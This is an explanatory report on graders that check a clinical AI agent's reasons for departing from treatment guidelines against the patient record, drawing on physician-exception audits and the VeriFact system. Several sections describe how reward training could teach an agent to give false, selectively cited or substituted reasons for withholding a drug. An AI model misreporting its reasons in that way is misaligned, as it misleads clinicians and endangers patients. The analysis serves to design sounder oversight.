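# Graders that check a clinical AI's stated reasons against the patient record

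## What the grader checks, and why a true statement may not be enough

A record-grounded grader is a model or program that checks a clinical AI system's stated reason for a decision against the patient's electronic health record, including its free-text notes and its tables of allergies, drugs, laboratory values and orders. The check matters most when the AI system (the agent) departs from a clinical guideline and claims that the guideline should not apply to this patient because of a finding, such as an allergy or a laboratory value. This is an exception claim, which the grader accepts or rejects. Developers can use the verdict as a reward when training the agent, and a hospital can require the grader's acceptance before anyone acts on a proposal.

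Guidelines are advice. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine defined them as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", informed by systematic reviews of the evidence and an assessment of benefits and harms. *Proposed New Definitions of Practice Guidelines for Health and Health Care* quotes that definition and lists England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) among the bodies with a similar one. NICE's *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018), last updated in September 2025, is a typical guideline. For people with reduced ejection fraction, whose left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood at each beat, it recommends offering four medicines together: an ACE inhibitor, a beta-blocker, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist (MRA) and an SGLT2 inhibitor. The 2026 European guideline, as Epocrates summarises it, recommends the same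 combination but allows either of two related drug types, an ARB or an ARNI, in place of the ACE inhibitor.

Some patients should not get the default. ACE inhibitors can cause angioedema, a swelling of the face, tongue or throat that can close the airway. The US label for lisinopril, a common ACE inhibitor, contraindicates it for anyone who has had angioedema from an earlier ACE inhibitor (reproduced in NDCList's *FDA Label for Lisinopril*). NICE includes that exception in its guideline, with a separate one for people who tolerate the drug badly in other ways. NICE also tells clinicians that the recommendations are not mandatory and that they remain responsible for decisions that suit the individual. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that the written syntheses medical AI relies on are fairly coarse and often hide uncertainty and differences between patients.

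But many departures are bad. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* that about a quarter of colorectal cancer patients receive a first treatment at odds with the guidelines, and that their care tends to cost more. Bellicini (2026) complains in *Bradycardia, Hyperkalemia, Renal Dysfunction, and Hypoglycemia in Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy* that doctors most often interrupt the heart failure drugs that save the most lives, frequently because of a laboratory change that is an expected effect of the drug. Whether a departure is excellent care or a lapse depends on the reason for it.

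### Paying for compliance, and paying for reasons

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Training therefore strengthens whatever the rule rewards. If the score rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not improve, researchers call this reward hacking.

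Several teams have trained models to agree with guidelines. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a paper on liver cancer, part of the reward scores the model's ranking of treatments against those consistent with guidelines. Lyu and colleagues trained a colorectal cancer treatment planner to search current US guidelines as it writes. Its reward credits a specific drug regimen only if the model has picked the right broad type of treatment. Five oncologists, who did not know who had written each plan, rated the model's plans for 79 cases level with oncologists' own for correctness and safety.

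That is a good result for patients whom the guidelines fit. For a patient with past angioedema, a reward based only on guideline compliance would reward the agent for prescribing the ACE inhibitor and penalize it for withholding the drug. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model trained with its own method can produce fluent recommendations that are wrong or out of date, and that clinicians have to assess safety separately. Guidelines can change quickly; Lyu and colleagues cite 241 updates to 88 US cancer guidelines in 2024.

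*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) scores a model against oncologists' actual decisions rather than guidelines, because oncologists often depart from guidelines and the model is meant to learn from those departures. Its training environment is built from the records of 950 patients in San Francisco. The agent starts with one line about the patient, asks for further facts and recommends a first treatment. A second model, which stays fixed during training, compares the whole exchange with what the patient's oncologist decided and wrote, and gives up to five points each for information gathering, treatment and reasoning. Under the better of two training methods, a small open model's score rose from 1.88 to 3.45 for treatment, but only from 1.93 to 2.79 for reasoning. GPT-5.2, without this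 training, scored 3.02 for reasoning.

This reward also needs a documented decision for comparison. When an agent proposes an exception for a new patient, no such decision exists, and the proposal can only be checked against the chart. If the grader excused any departure that came with a reason, an agent could skip any drug, write "documented allergy" and collect the reward. Language models can easily produce a plausible reason. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, describe the general problem as an asymmetry between generating an answer, which is easy, and checking it, which takes expertise.

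### From a reason to a score

A record-grounded grader is meant to reward only justified exceptions. It receives the agent's decision and stated reason, and splits the reason into atomic claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false on their own. For each claim, it retrieves the relevant entries and notes from the chart and judges whether they support the claim, contradict it, or don't address it. It then combines these verdicts into a score. The grader can err by accepting an unjustified exception claim (false acceptance) or rejecting a justified one (false rejection).

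An ordinary program can do part of the checking, such as looking up a potassium value and its time. Free text usually calls for an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to assess another model's output. The prompt contains the claim, the retrieved passages and the criteria, and the judge returns a label or a score. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, have the judge answer yes or no and use the probability it assigns to "yes", relative to "no", as the score.

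There appears to be no published trial of a grader built for guideline exceptions. The evidence comes from related tasks, including audits in which reviewers checked physicians' exceptions by hand and training that rewarded a model for findings supported by the chart. The closest benchmark, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gave sixteen AI systems 750 audit questions about real hospital patients, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An LLM judge split each report into atomic claims and compared each claim with the evidence it cited. The systems were auditing past care and had no decision of their own to defend, so their reports may be more candid than those of a system justifying its own exception.

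The judge found 87% to 97% of the claims supported, depending on the system. Among the rest, "unverifiable" claims outnumbered contradicted ones by at least three to one, though "unverifiable" is broader than "not addressed" because it also includes claims with no usable citation. If exception claims behave similarly, how a grader treats claims the record doesn't address will decide more cases than how it treats claims the record contradicts. One patient in the benchmark had cirrhosis and fluid in the abdomen, and the record gave no indication that anyone had sampled the fluid. Seven of the sixteen systems still reported that infection of the fluid had been ruled out.

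### An invented case: the ACE inhibitor withheld

In an invented case, a patient has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. The agent withholds the ACE inhibitor, citing "angioedema on lisinopril" and a potassium of 5.8 mmol/L. (ACE inhibitors can raise potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.) The chart's allergy list gives the reaction to lisinopril as "cough". The laboratory table shows the 5.8, and also a repeat sample from two hours later, at 4.4.

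This reason raises four separate questions: whether the finding is in the chart, whether it justifies this deviation, whether the agent left out contrary evidence, and whether the agent based its decision on that reason.

The chart shows the potassium of 5.8, but its allergy list doesn't mention angioedema. It is debatable whether the grader should call the angioedema claim contradicted or not addressed, because a patient who coughed on lisinopril could also have had angioedema from it. A careful grader would search the notes before deciding. If the notes don't mention angioedema either, the claim is unsupported under either label. If the grader splits the reason into three claims (the patient took lisinopril, it caused angioedema, potassium was 5.8) and averages the verdicts, it awards two thirds, even though the failed claim is the one that would have ruled the drug out.

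Judging whether a finding justifies the deviation requires medical knowledge as well as the chart. Real angioedema would justify withholding the drug, and a cough bad enough to count as intolerance might too. For intolerance other than angioedema, NICE recommends replacing the ACE inhibitor with an ARNI. After angioedema, it leaves out the ARNI and suggests considering an ARB. So if the agent cites angioedema when the patient only had a cough, it could be right to withhold lisinopril, but its false reason could still keep the patient from getting an ARNI.

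The potassium reading of 5.8 is a weaker reason than it looks. Bellicini's commentary, which is one cardiologist's view, treats values up to 5.5 as generally well tolerated and values above 6.0 as an absolute contraindication, so 5.8 falls between the two. She adds that when a patient's kidneys filter adequately, a high reading is often an artefact of damaged blood cells or a laboratory delay. *Recommendations for the management of hyperkalemia in patients receiving renin–angiotensin–aldosterone system inhibitors* advises repeating a raised result, and cites UK guidance to do so within three days for values of 5.5 to 5.9. A single reading of 5.8 therefore justifies a second blood test and perhaps a short delay.

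To judge this, the grader needs the medical standard as well as the chart. Zhang and colleagues tested an LLM judge on 5,000 partial runs of a diagnostic agent. Its ratings reliably separated runs heading for a correct diagnosis from runs heading for a wrong one only when the prompt included the guideline. A diagnosis is easier to judge than a justified exception because it has a right answer. Chatrath and colleagues found a similar problem when clinicians reviewed the AI reports behind the benchmark's reference answers. In two samples, misapplied criteria made up 38% and 53% of the errors the clinicians flagged, and missed evidence made up 24%.

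The agent also left out the repeat potassium of 4.4. This is selective citation, giving only the true findings that favour a decision. "Potassium was 5.8" remains true after the repeat test, so a grader that checks only the claims it receives will mark it supported. The later value would contradict "potassium is 5.8", but the verdict should not depend on the verb tense. To catch the omission, the grader has to look up every potassium value around the decision, including those the agent didn't mention. Chatrath and colleagues score omissions separately, using the share of required findings that a report covers. Two models with similar support scores differed in coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 90% of its claims supported and covered 60% of the required findings, whereas Claude Opus 5 had 88% supported and covered 84%. Clinicians had listed four to eleven required findings in advance for each type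 of question. A grader of exception claims would need such a list for every kind of exception, or some way of generating one.

A stated reason is faithful if it drove the decision, whether or not it is true. If the agent misread "cough" as angioedema and acted on that, its reason is false but faithful. It may instead have withheld the drug for another reason and looked for support afterwards. A log of the agent's actions helps a little, because if the agent never opened the allergy list, its claim did not come from there. But the log doesn't show how much weight the agent gave each item it retrieved. In the cirrhosis case, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to get credit for flagging the missing fluid test, yet it still answered a definite "No" where the reference answer was that data were lacking. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) proposes testing this more directly by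 removing results from the chart to see which ones the agent was relying on. Here, a tester would delete the allergy entry and the 5.8 and run the agent again. If it still withholds the ACE inhibitor, neither finding was necessary to the decision.

### What a false reason earns

Suppose the grader accepts an unsupported claim with probability *a*. The agent earns *R* when the claim passes and loses *P* when the grader catches it. The expected return is

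*aR* − (1 − *a*)*P*

If *R* and *P* are both 1 and the grader accepts one unsupported claim in five (*a* = 0.2), the return is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and training will tend to suppress false reasons. If it accepts three in five (*a* = 0.6), the return is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and training will tend to reinforce them. The sign changes at *a* = *P*/(*R* + *P*), which is 0.5 here. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training produces more attempts like those that score well, including ones that happen to contain a false reason. Chen and colleagues use training methods that compare each attempt with others on the same patient instead of with zero, so a false reason is reinforced whenever it scores above that group's average.

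A larger penalty deters lying, but it also falls on honest claims that the grader wrongly rejects. With *P* at 4, the grader could accept nearly four in five unsupported claims before lying earned a positive average score. If it rejects three in ten justified exceptions, however, an honest exception earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with *P* at 1 and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 with *P* at 4. An agent that could get zero by following the guideline would then do better never to claim an exception, and would put the angioedema patient back on lisinopril.

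The same sum applies when a finding is true but does not justify the exception. A grader that only looks up the value will pass the potassium of 5.8 every time, because that value is in the record. *a* is then 1 and the term with *P* is zero, so even a large penalty has no effect.

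## Physicians' exceptions checked by hand against the chart

Physicians were recording exceptions to guidelines in electronic charts long before AI agents could propose any, and several research teams have checked those exceptions. In these audits, the physician plays the agent's role, and a panel of colleagues or pharmacists plays the grader's. The results give some idea of how often a stated reason is valid and how often a valid reason goes unrecorded.

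### Exceptions to quality measures

A quality measure turns a guideline recommendation into a number, such as the share of heart failure patients who take a beta-blocker. A patient who shouldn't have the drug lowers that figure unless the physician can record an exception. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarises a study in which Stephen Persell of Northwestern University and colleagues added that option to the alerts in one center's record system in 2008. Over seven months, physicians recorded 650 exceptions to 16 measures of chronic disease care and prevention, 36 of them without any medical reason. A peer-review panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

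The overall acceptance rate is higher than the rate for harder cases because of preventive services. According to the counts in Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, these accounted for 336 of the 614 exceptions, and the panel faulted only two of them. It accepted 241 of the other 278, or 87%. The panel judged ten of about 93 diabetes exceptions inappropriate and eight uncertain. For heart failure, it judged none inappropriate and two uncertain.

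Persell's team concluded that peer review can bring "myths and misconceptions" to light, which suggests that some physicians had the patient's facts right and the medicine wrong. Other entries were about the facts themselves. In 78 cases the clinician said that the patient didn't have the diagnosis behind the alert, and the reviewers seem to have disagreed with about eight of them, a higher rate than for exceptions overall. (The chart may be the one at fault in such a dispute, since diagnosis lists can be wrong.)

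The panel then told physicians about its objections. Eight of the 19 inappropriate exceptions led to a change in the patient's care, as did two of 12 uncertain ones. Each of the 650 reviews took just under five minutes, so each of the ten changes took up to five and a half hours of reviewing. The team thought the process would have to become more efficient to last.

A larger American study tested exceptions that software had extracted from charts. It covered four drug recommendations for 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease at five internal medicine and cardiology practices in 2006 and 2007. Only 3.5% of the patients for whom a drug was recommended had an exception and went without it. Reviewers checked 538 randomly chosen records by hand and confirmed 92.6% of the exceptions the software reported, most of them contraindications, allergies or intolerances. This rate is close to Persell's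 but measures only whether a person reading the record also finds an exception there.

Physicians in that study often prescribed the drug to patients who did have an exception. So physicians often still have a choice when a contraindication is documented, and finding one in the chart is not enough for a grader to determine why the physician (or the agent) withheld the drug.

### Overridden drug alerts

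Physicians are more often judged wrong when they dismiss a warning about a prescription. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied alerts about drug interactions likely to cause serious injury, using data from 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. To override an alert, the prescriber had to pick a reason from a short menu. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. They based this judgment mainly on which two drugs were involved. For example, they counted overriding an alert for sildenafil with nitroglycerin as inappropriate because the combination can make blood pressure fall sharply.

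A pharmacist then checked the stated reasons for the other 338 overrides against the patients' charts. The timing supported prescribers' claims that the patient already tolerated the combination in 63 of 78 cases. Prescribers said they would monitor the patient in 121 cases but ordered the test in time in only 43 of them.

"Will monitor" is hard to grade because it is a promise, which the chart can neither support nor contradict on the day of the decision. Slight and colleagues allowed three days for a methotrexate test and twelve weeks for creatine kinase, a marker of muscle damage. A training reward would have to wait as long. If the grader accepted the promise immediately, the agent could always pass by giving this reason.

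In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues counted 4.2 million overridden alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia over 31 months, or 95% of all alerts shown. Physicians could type a reason, but 68% of the 13,461 typed entries were meaningless, such as a single letter, "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Typed entries accompanied only 0.3% of overrides, so the menu of reasons is more informative. None of its options named a finding about the patient. Physicians chose "Physician Approved Override" 43% of the time and "No Overridden Reason Selected" 38% of the time.

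Two clinical pharmacists read the charts behind 307 overrides and judged 244 of them (79%) appropriate. The rate was lowest for allergy alerts, where they judged 39 of 74 overrides appropriate. A grader that scored only the stated reasons would have failed nearly all of these physicians, although most of their decisions were sound.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 such studies and found that between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with each other, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.97 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But each team wrote its own criteria. One team judged 12% of interaction overrides from 2009 to 2011 appropriate, while Slight's team judged 68% appropriate for the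 same years. An AI grader could match its developers' labels as closely as these reviewers matched each other and still apply a standard that another hospital would reject.

### Departures from an AI system's advice

In a recent trial, the AI instead advised the clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For about half of the officers in the trial, GPT-4o read the notes during the consultation and returned advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups.

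A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, meaning a critical concern. They rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but found the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Those 284 include cases where the clinician followed the advice, because the panel judged whether the choice to follow or not follow it was clinically justified. According to Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram, the panel accepted 180 of 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, 86 of 573 to follow it partly, and 18 of 232 to disregard it.

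Even so, 18 of 232 is very low. The article gives no criteria for "justified" beyond that question, and since the panel approved of nearly all the advice, it may have judged decisions mostly by whether they followed good advice. The officers were free to disregard the model, and the article mentions no requirement to explain why. If an officer had a good reason but didn't state it, the panel could easily have mistaken the decision for an error.

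Some departures were clearly right. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of an earlier version of the same tool, in which physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses. Clinicians followed the potentially harmful advice at least partly in 67 of those cases and did not follow it in the other 48. The reviewers had rated all but 14 of the 1,469 responses as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones received that rating, and a reward for guideline compliance would have favored them.

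### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Decisions reviewed | Number | Reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persell's study, in Global Family Doctor | Exceptions to quality measures | 614 | 93.6% |
| Coronary patients at five US practices | Exceptions reported by software | 538 records | 92.6% |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | Overrides of various drug alerts | 307 | 79.5% |
| Slight and colleagues | Overrides of interaction alerts | 496 | 68.2% |
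| Agweyu and colleagues, trial | Partial or full departures from AI advice | 805 | 12.9% |

Much of the spread comes from what the physician was doing at the time. Recording an exception to a quality measure takes a little deliberate work, and a physician who has no reason for one can skip it. An alert interrupts a prescription, and overriding it is the quickest way to get back to prescribing. At the Saudi hospitals, physicians could override an alert by typing a single letter.

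Sampling matters too, because Slight's team picked the clinicians who overrode most often and the Kenyan panel saw only cases that the model had flagged as serious. The standards also differed, as Poly's review suggests. Reviewers in Boston used a list of dangerous drug pairs, while those in Riyadh considered the whole clinical picture.

Persell's physicians gained no money from an exception, and the team warned that the findings might not hold if they did. Evidence from England is somewhat reassuring. Family practices there were paid for meeting quality targets and could exclude patients from the count. Contemporary Pediatrics' *exception reporting improves pay performance benefits* reports on an analysis of 8,105 practices by Tim Doran and colleagues, who found that practices rarely excluded patients to hide missed targets. But those doctors also had to consider their patients, colleagues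 and licenses. An agent in training has none of these restraints and may be rewarded thousands of times for the same unjustified exception, so the 94% figure doesn't predict how honest its exceptions will be.

The share of a grader's rejections that are mistaken also depends on the mix of appropriate and inappropriate exceptions. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects one in ten appropriate exceptions and correctly rejects eight in ten inappropriate ones. Given 1,000 exceptions in the proportions Persell found, it would reject about 94 appropriate ones and 25 inappropriate ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections would be mistakes. In the proportions Slight found, it would reject 68 appropriate ones and 254 inappropriate ones, and only about one in five rejections would be mistakes. An agent's mix can shift during training, so developers can't rely on a single measurement of the grader made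 at the start.

### When the chart is silent

False rejections often happen because the search stops too early. In the study of coronary patients, reviewers also read 592 charts that the software had scored as failures because it found neither the recommended drug nor an exception. The reviewers found one or the other in 74.6% of them. The software was unreliable when it reported no exception, although the exceptions it did report were fairly reliable. Similarly, Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of 80 overrides where the prescriber had chosen "other" without explanation.

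Physicians don't record some of their reasons in the notes. In *Reasons for Not Prescribing Guideline-recommended Medications to Adults With Heart Failure*, Steinman, Dimaano and colleagues (2013) reviewed the charts of 295 US veterans who were missing one or both of two recommended treatments, a beta-blocker and an ACE inhibitor or ARB. They then interviewed 62 of the clinicians responsible, each about one patient. They found an average of 0.8 reasons per patient in the charts and 1.6 in the interviews.

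Most of the gap between charts and interviews was in contextual reasons, which have to do with the patient's life or the way care is organized. For patients without an ACE inhibitor or ARB, contextual reasons appeared in 17% of charts and 64% of interviews, while biomedical reasons, such as poor kidney function or low blood pressure, appeared in 58% of charts and 70% of interviews. The most common contextual reason was that another clinician was also managing the patient. Others were that the patient disliked medicines or didn't take them, and that the clinician thought the drug wasn't indicated.

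A grader that treated "not addressed" as false would have rejected any reason clinicians gave for 85 of the 243 patients without an ACE inhibitor or ARB, because those patients had no documented reason. Every clinician interviewed gave at least one reason. How often the grader rejected reasons would also have depended on local note-writing habits, because the share of patients with a documented reason ranged from 43% to 80% across the four sites, and differences between their patients didn't explain the gap.

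A grader would have some advantage over the chart reviewers. Steinman and colleagues counted a reason only if someone had linked it to the decision, explicitly or by strong implication. When they looked for contraindications that nobody had cited, they found them in 20% to 27% of the patients without a documented reason. An agent's exception claim links the reason to the decision, so the grader only has to find the reason, such as low blood pressure, in the chart. The grader can't confirm a conversation about side effects that nobody wrote down.

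The interviews don't prove that the care was good, though. Only about half of the invited clinicians took part, and the researchers didn't judge whether the reasons were appropriate. People asked to explain a decision can usually give a reason, but it may not be the one they acted on. "Another doctor is handling it" could be sensible, or it could mean that each doctor was waiting for the other. Some clinicians also seemed unaware of a reason that a colleague had clearly documented in the chart. *Adherence to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Hospitalized Older People with Heart Failure*, a 2025 study, is more favorable and concludes that the reasons for deviating from guidelines were mainly well-considered.

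### Reject, ask or escalate

When the chart doesn't mention a reason the agent gives, the grader has to consider what other information the agent had. Suppose the agent claims that a patient refused a beta-blocker, and the chart records no refusal. If the agent has seen only the chart, it has no source for the claim, and the grader can fairly reject it. But if the agent has talked to the patient, the refusal may be real and not yet recorded, so the grader also needs the transcript of that conversation.

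Rejecting every unsupported claim is the simplest rule and the hardest to exploit with invented facts. But it would also reject most of the contextual reasons that Steinman's clinicians gave. An agent trained under this rule would also learn which reasons are accepted. Most of the veterans with a contextual reason in the chart also had a biomedical one there, so an agent that withheld a drug because the patient wouldn't take it could often cite low blood pressure instead. The grader would accept that reason because the chart supported it, even though it wasn't the real one.

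The grader could instead ask for evidence before scoring the claim. In the invented lisinopril case, a call to the patient might settle whether the "cough" had come with swelling of the face. The answer has to come from the patient or a clinician, because otherwise the agent would be supplying the evidence for its own claim. Steinman and colleagues wanted record systems to let physicians enter biomedical and contextual reasons directly, and to respond with help. If a physician withheld a beta-blocker because of lung disease, for instance, the system could show advice on prescribing it safely. Asking for evidence works less well in training on old records, because nobody is left to ask. Developers can leave such claims unscored or have a second model play the patient, but the simulated answers aren't evidence about the real patient.

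Escalating to a person is practical if exceptions are rare. In the coronary study, at most about 1,650 of the 47,075 patients had an exception and went without the drug. At Persell's figure of five minutes each, reviewing all of them would take under 140 hours. Reviewing every override at the Saudi hospitals at the same rate would take about 350,000 hours. Who reviews the exceptions matters as much as how long it takes, because a physician who reads the same chart can only guess at what is missing from it. The claim should go to someone who knows the patient or can call them.

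## Checking claims against notes and tables: VeriFact and DOSSIER

A training run can produce thousands of exception claims, too many for physicians to check at five minutes each, so software would have to read the charts. VeriFact, a system from Stanford University, checks statements about a patient against the free-text notes. DOSSIER, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Amazon, checks them against tables of drugs, vital signs and laboratory values. The developers tested both systems on ordinary statements about patients, not on reasons for departing from a guideline.

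### How VeriFact reaches a verdict

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a hospital stay. Each patient has two versions, one written by a physician and one written by an LLM from the patient's notes.

VeriFact first splits the text where the topic shifts, into passages of up to about 100 words. An LLM (Llama 3.1 70B) then rewrites each passage as atomic claims, which are simple sentences that each relate one subject to one object. VeriFact does the same with every note in the chart except the discharge summary. It stores the resulting statements, which Chung and colleagues call facts, in a searchable database.

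VeriFact then runs two searches for facts relevant to each claim. A dense search converts the claim and the facts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so "kidney failure" can match "renal insufficiency". A sparse search matches the words themselves, which helps with drug names. VeriFact merges the results, and a second model, the reranker, processes the claim together with each candidate fact and scores the fact's relevance. The top facts, 50 at most, go to an LLM judge, in most set-ups with the time and type of each fact's source note.

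The judge gives each claim a label and a short explanation. "Supported" means the chart fully backs the claim, and "Not Addressed" means the chart doesn't mention it. "Not Supported" covers claims that the chart contradicts or only partly backs.

One of the LLM-written summaries described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and attributed his intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube) to worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes recording that he was intubated for a procedure and that the tube was removed shortly after he returned to intensive care. The judge labelled the claim Not Supported.

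An exception claim is also a claim about why something happened, so it can be wrong about the cause in the same way. If the LLM had split the sentence into "the patient was intubated" and "the patient had septic shock", it would have dropped the error, which was in the words "due to", and both halves might have passed. Similarly, a patient can have taken lisinopril and had angioedema when a food allergy caused the swelling. The splitter therefore has to keep a cause and its effect in one claim, even though this makes the claim less atomic.

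The verdict on the intubation is open to some doubt. Doctors might intubate a patient for a procedure because he is too unstable for sedation alone, and the shock would then be part of the reason. The check was also possible only because nurses had written down a reason, and no such note exists for an agent's own decision.

The judge also used the two negative labels inconsistently in the same summary. VeriFact marked 27 of the summary's 30 claims Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed. The two Not Supported claims were the intubation and a history of cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle). The judge explained that the retrieved facts did not mention cardiomyopathy. They didn't mention vomiting either, but the judge labelled that claim Not Addressed.

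A stricter prompt might help. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a judge compares claims with a summary by the patient's own clinician. Its prompt reserves "contradicted" for claims that are incompatible with the summary, such as those that name a different drug or value. Anything the summary neither states nor rules out is "not addressed", however plausible. The prompt also treats certainty as part of the claim, so if the clinician had raised angioedema only as a possibility and the agent stated it as fact, the judge would have to call the claim contradicted.

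That rule suits exception claims, because possible angioedema is a reason to ask the patient about it, while confirmed angioedema is a reason never to give the drug again. But the prompt applies the rule just as strictly to claims that hedge what the clinician stated outright. An agent that wrote "possible angioedema" about a confirmed reaction would also fail, although its caution would do little harm.

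### What the agreement figures measure

Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. They split both versions of each patient's summary into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 labelled each statement after searching the patient's notes. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the reference answer. For the 478 statements where all three labels differed, two more physicians decided, with a third to break ties.

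In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact agreed with the reference answers on up to 92.7% of statements, while clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. The final paper came out in the journal *NEJM AI* in December 2025. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives its figure as 93.2%, again against 88.5% between clinicians. The released data now contain 13,070 statements, according to Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, who also list the newer judges they tried, from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The preprint has the more detailed breakdown:

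| Text checked | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact, three labels | VeriFact, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| LLM-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Physician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |
| Physician-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |

The last column merges Not Supported and Not Addressed into one negative label. VeriFact's figures are probably a little optimistic, because they are the best of 72 combinations of settings that Chung and colleagues compared on the same 100 patients.

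The headline comparison sets VeriFact's result for sentences against the clinicians' result for atomic claims. When both were scored on atomic claims, VeriFact matched the clinicians on LLM-written text and scored eight points lower on physician-written text. The comparison also favors VeriFact because its score measures agreement with a majority vote, while the clinicians' score measures agreement between individuals. A majority vote is easier to agree with because it cancels out some individual errors. To establish that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task, as the preprint suggests, the researchers would have to score each clinician against a majority that excluded that clinician's own vote.

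A grader's main job is to catch unsupported claims, and the LLM-written summaries contained few of them. The clinicians' raw agreement on the atomic claims was 88.5%, and their Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.88. These figures imply that the clinicians marked more than 90% of the claims Supported. A grader that accepted every claim would have scored about as high as VeriFact's 89.3%.

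The physician-written summaries are a better test. The physicians who wrote them knew things from the bedside and from other wards that are missing from MIMIC-III, which consists mostly of intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports. By the same calculation, a little under two thirds of the atomic claims were Supported, so VeriFact's 79.2% is well above what a grader would get by accepting everything. If it wrongly accepted as many claims as it wrongly rejected, it accepted almost three in ten of the unsupported claims and rejected about one in six of the supported ones. With equal rewards and penalties, a false acceptance rate of 0.3 would be low enough for training to discourage false reasons, at least at the start.

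An agent that has talked to the patient is like these physicians, while one that has read only the chart is more like the LLM that wrote the summaries. Chung and colleagues expect VeriFact's accuracy on an LLM's draft to fall towards the lower figure once a clinician edits the draft and adds new information.

VeriFact was weakest at telling the two negative labels apart. When the record didn't support a statement, VeriFact chose Not Supported too often and Not Addressed too rarely. In the set-up the preprint examines most closely, it marked no sentences from the LLM-written summaries as Not Addressed. Merging the labels therefore raises its score on physician-written text by 12 to 14 points. But a grader needs the distinction to decide whether to reject an exception claim or ask for evidence.

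The clinicians struggled here as well. At least one of them chose Not Supported for 3,402 statements, and on those they agreed only 31% to 34% of the time, depending on the type of text. Gwet's AC1 was between 0.00 and 0.09, which is close to chance. Part of the drop comes from how these statements were selected, because one Not Supported vote is enough to include a statement, and a two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement. Even so, all 478 three-way splits are in this group, which, together with the agreement rates, implies that the three clinicians unanimously chose Not Supported for only about 7% of it.

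The reference answers are therefore least reliable for the claims that matter most in grading. If two clinicians think a note supports "severe intolerance" and a third doesn't, the reference answer is Supported, and a grader that gives the third clinician's answer is marked wrong. Developers could reduce this problem by writing down what counts as support for each kind of exception before anyone labels the test data.

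### When the search misses the evidence

A judge can assess a claim only against the facts the search has found. Of the four settings Chung and colleagues varied, the number of retrieved facts made the most difference. With the reranker on, a search across all admissions, and facts sorted by date, two-label agreement on the LLM-written atomic claims was 72.1% with five facts, 78.2% with ten, 86.0% with 25 and 89.3% with 50. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware allowed.

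With five retrieved facts, most of VeriFact's errors must have been false rejections. VeriFact disagreed with the reference answer on 28% of the claims, but fewer than one in ten claims were unsupported, so false acceptances can account for at most about ten of those 28 percentage points. The remaining errors, on at least 18% of the claims, were rejections of claims that the chart supported, and VeriFact reached the right verdict on most of those once it had more facts. A verdict of "not addressed" therefore means only that the retrieved facts didn't include support for the claim, and the chart may still contain some. Before rejecting an exception because of this verdict, a grader should search again with more results and different wording.

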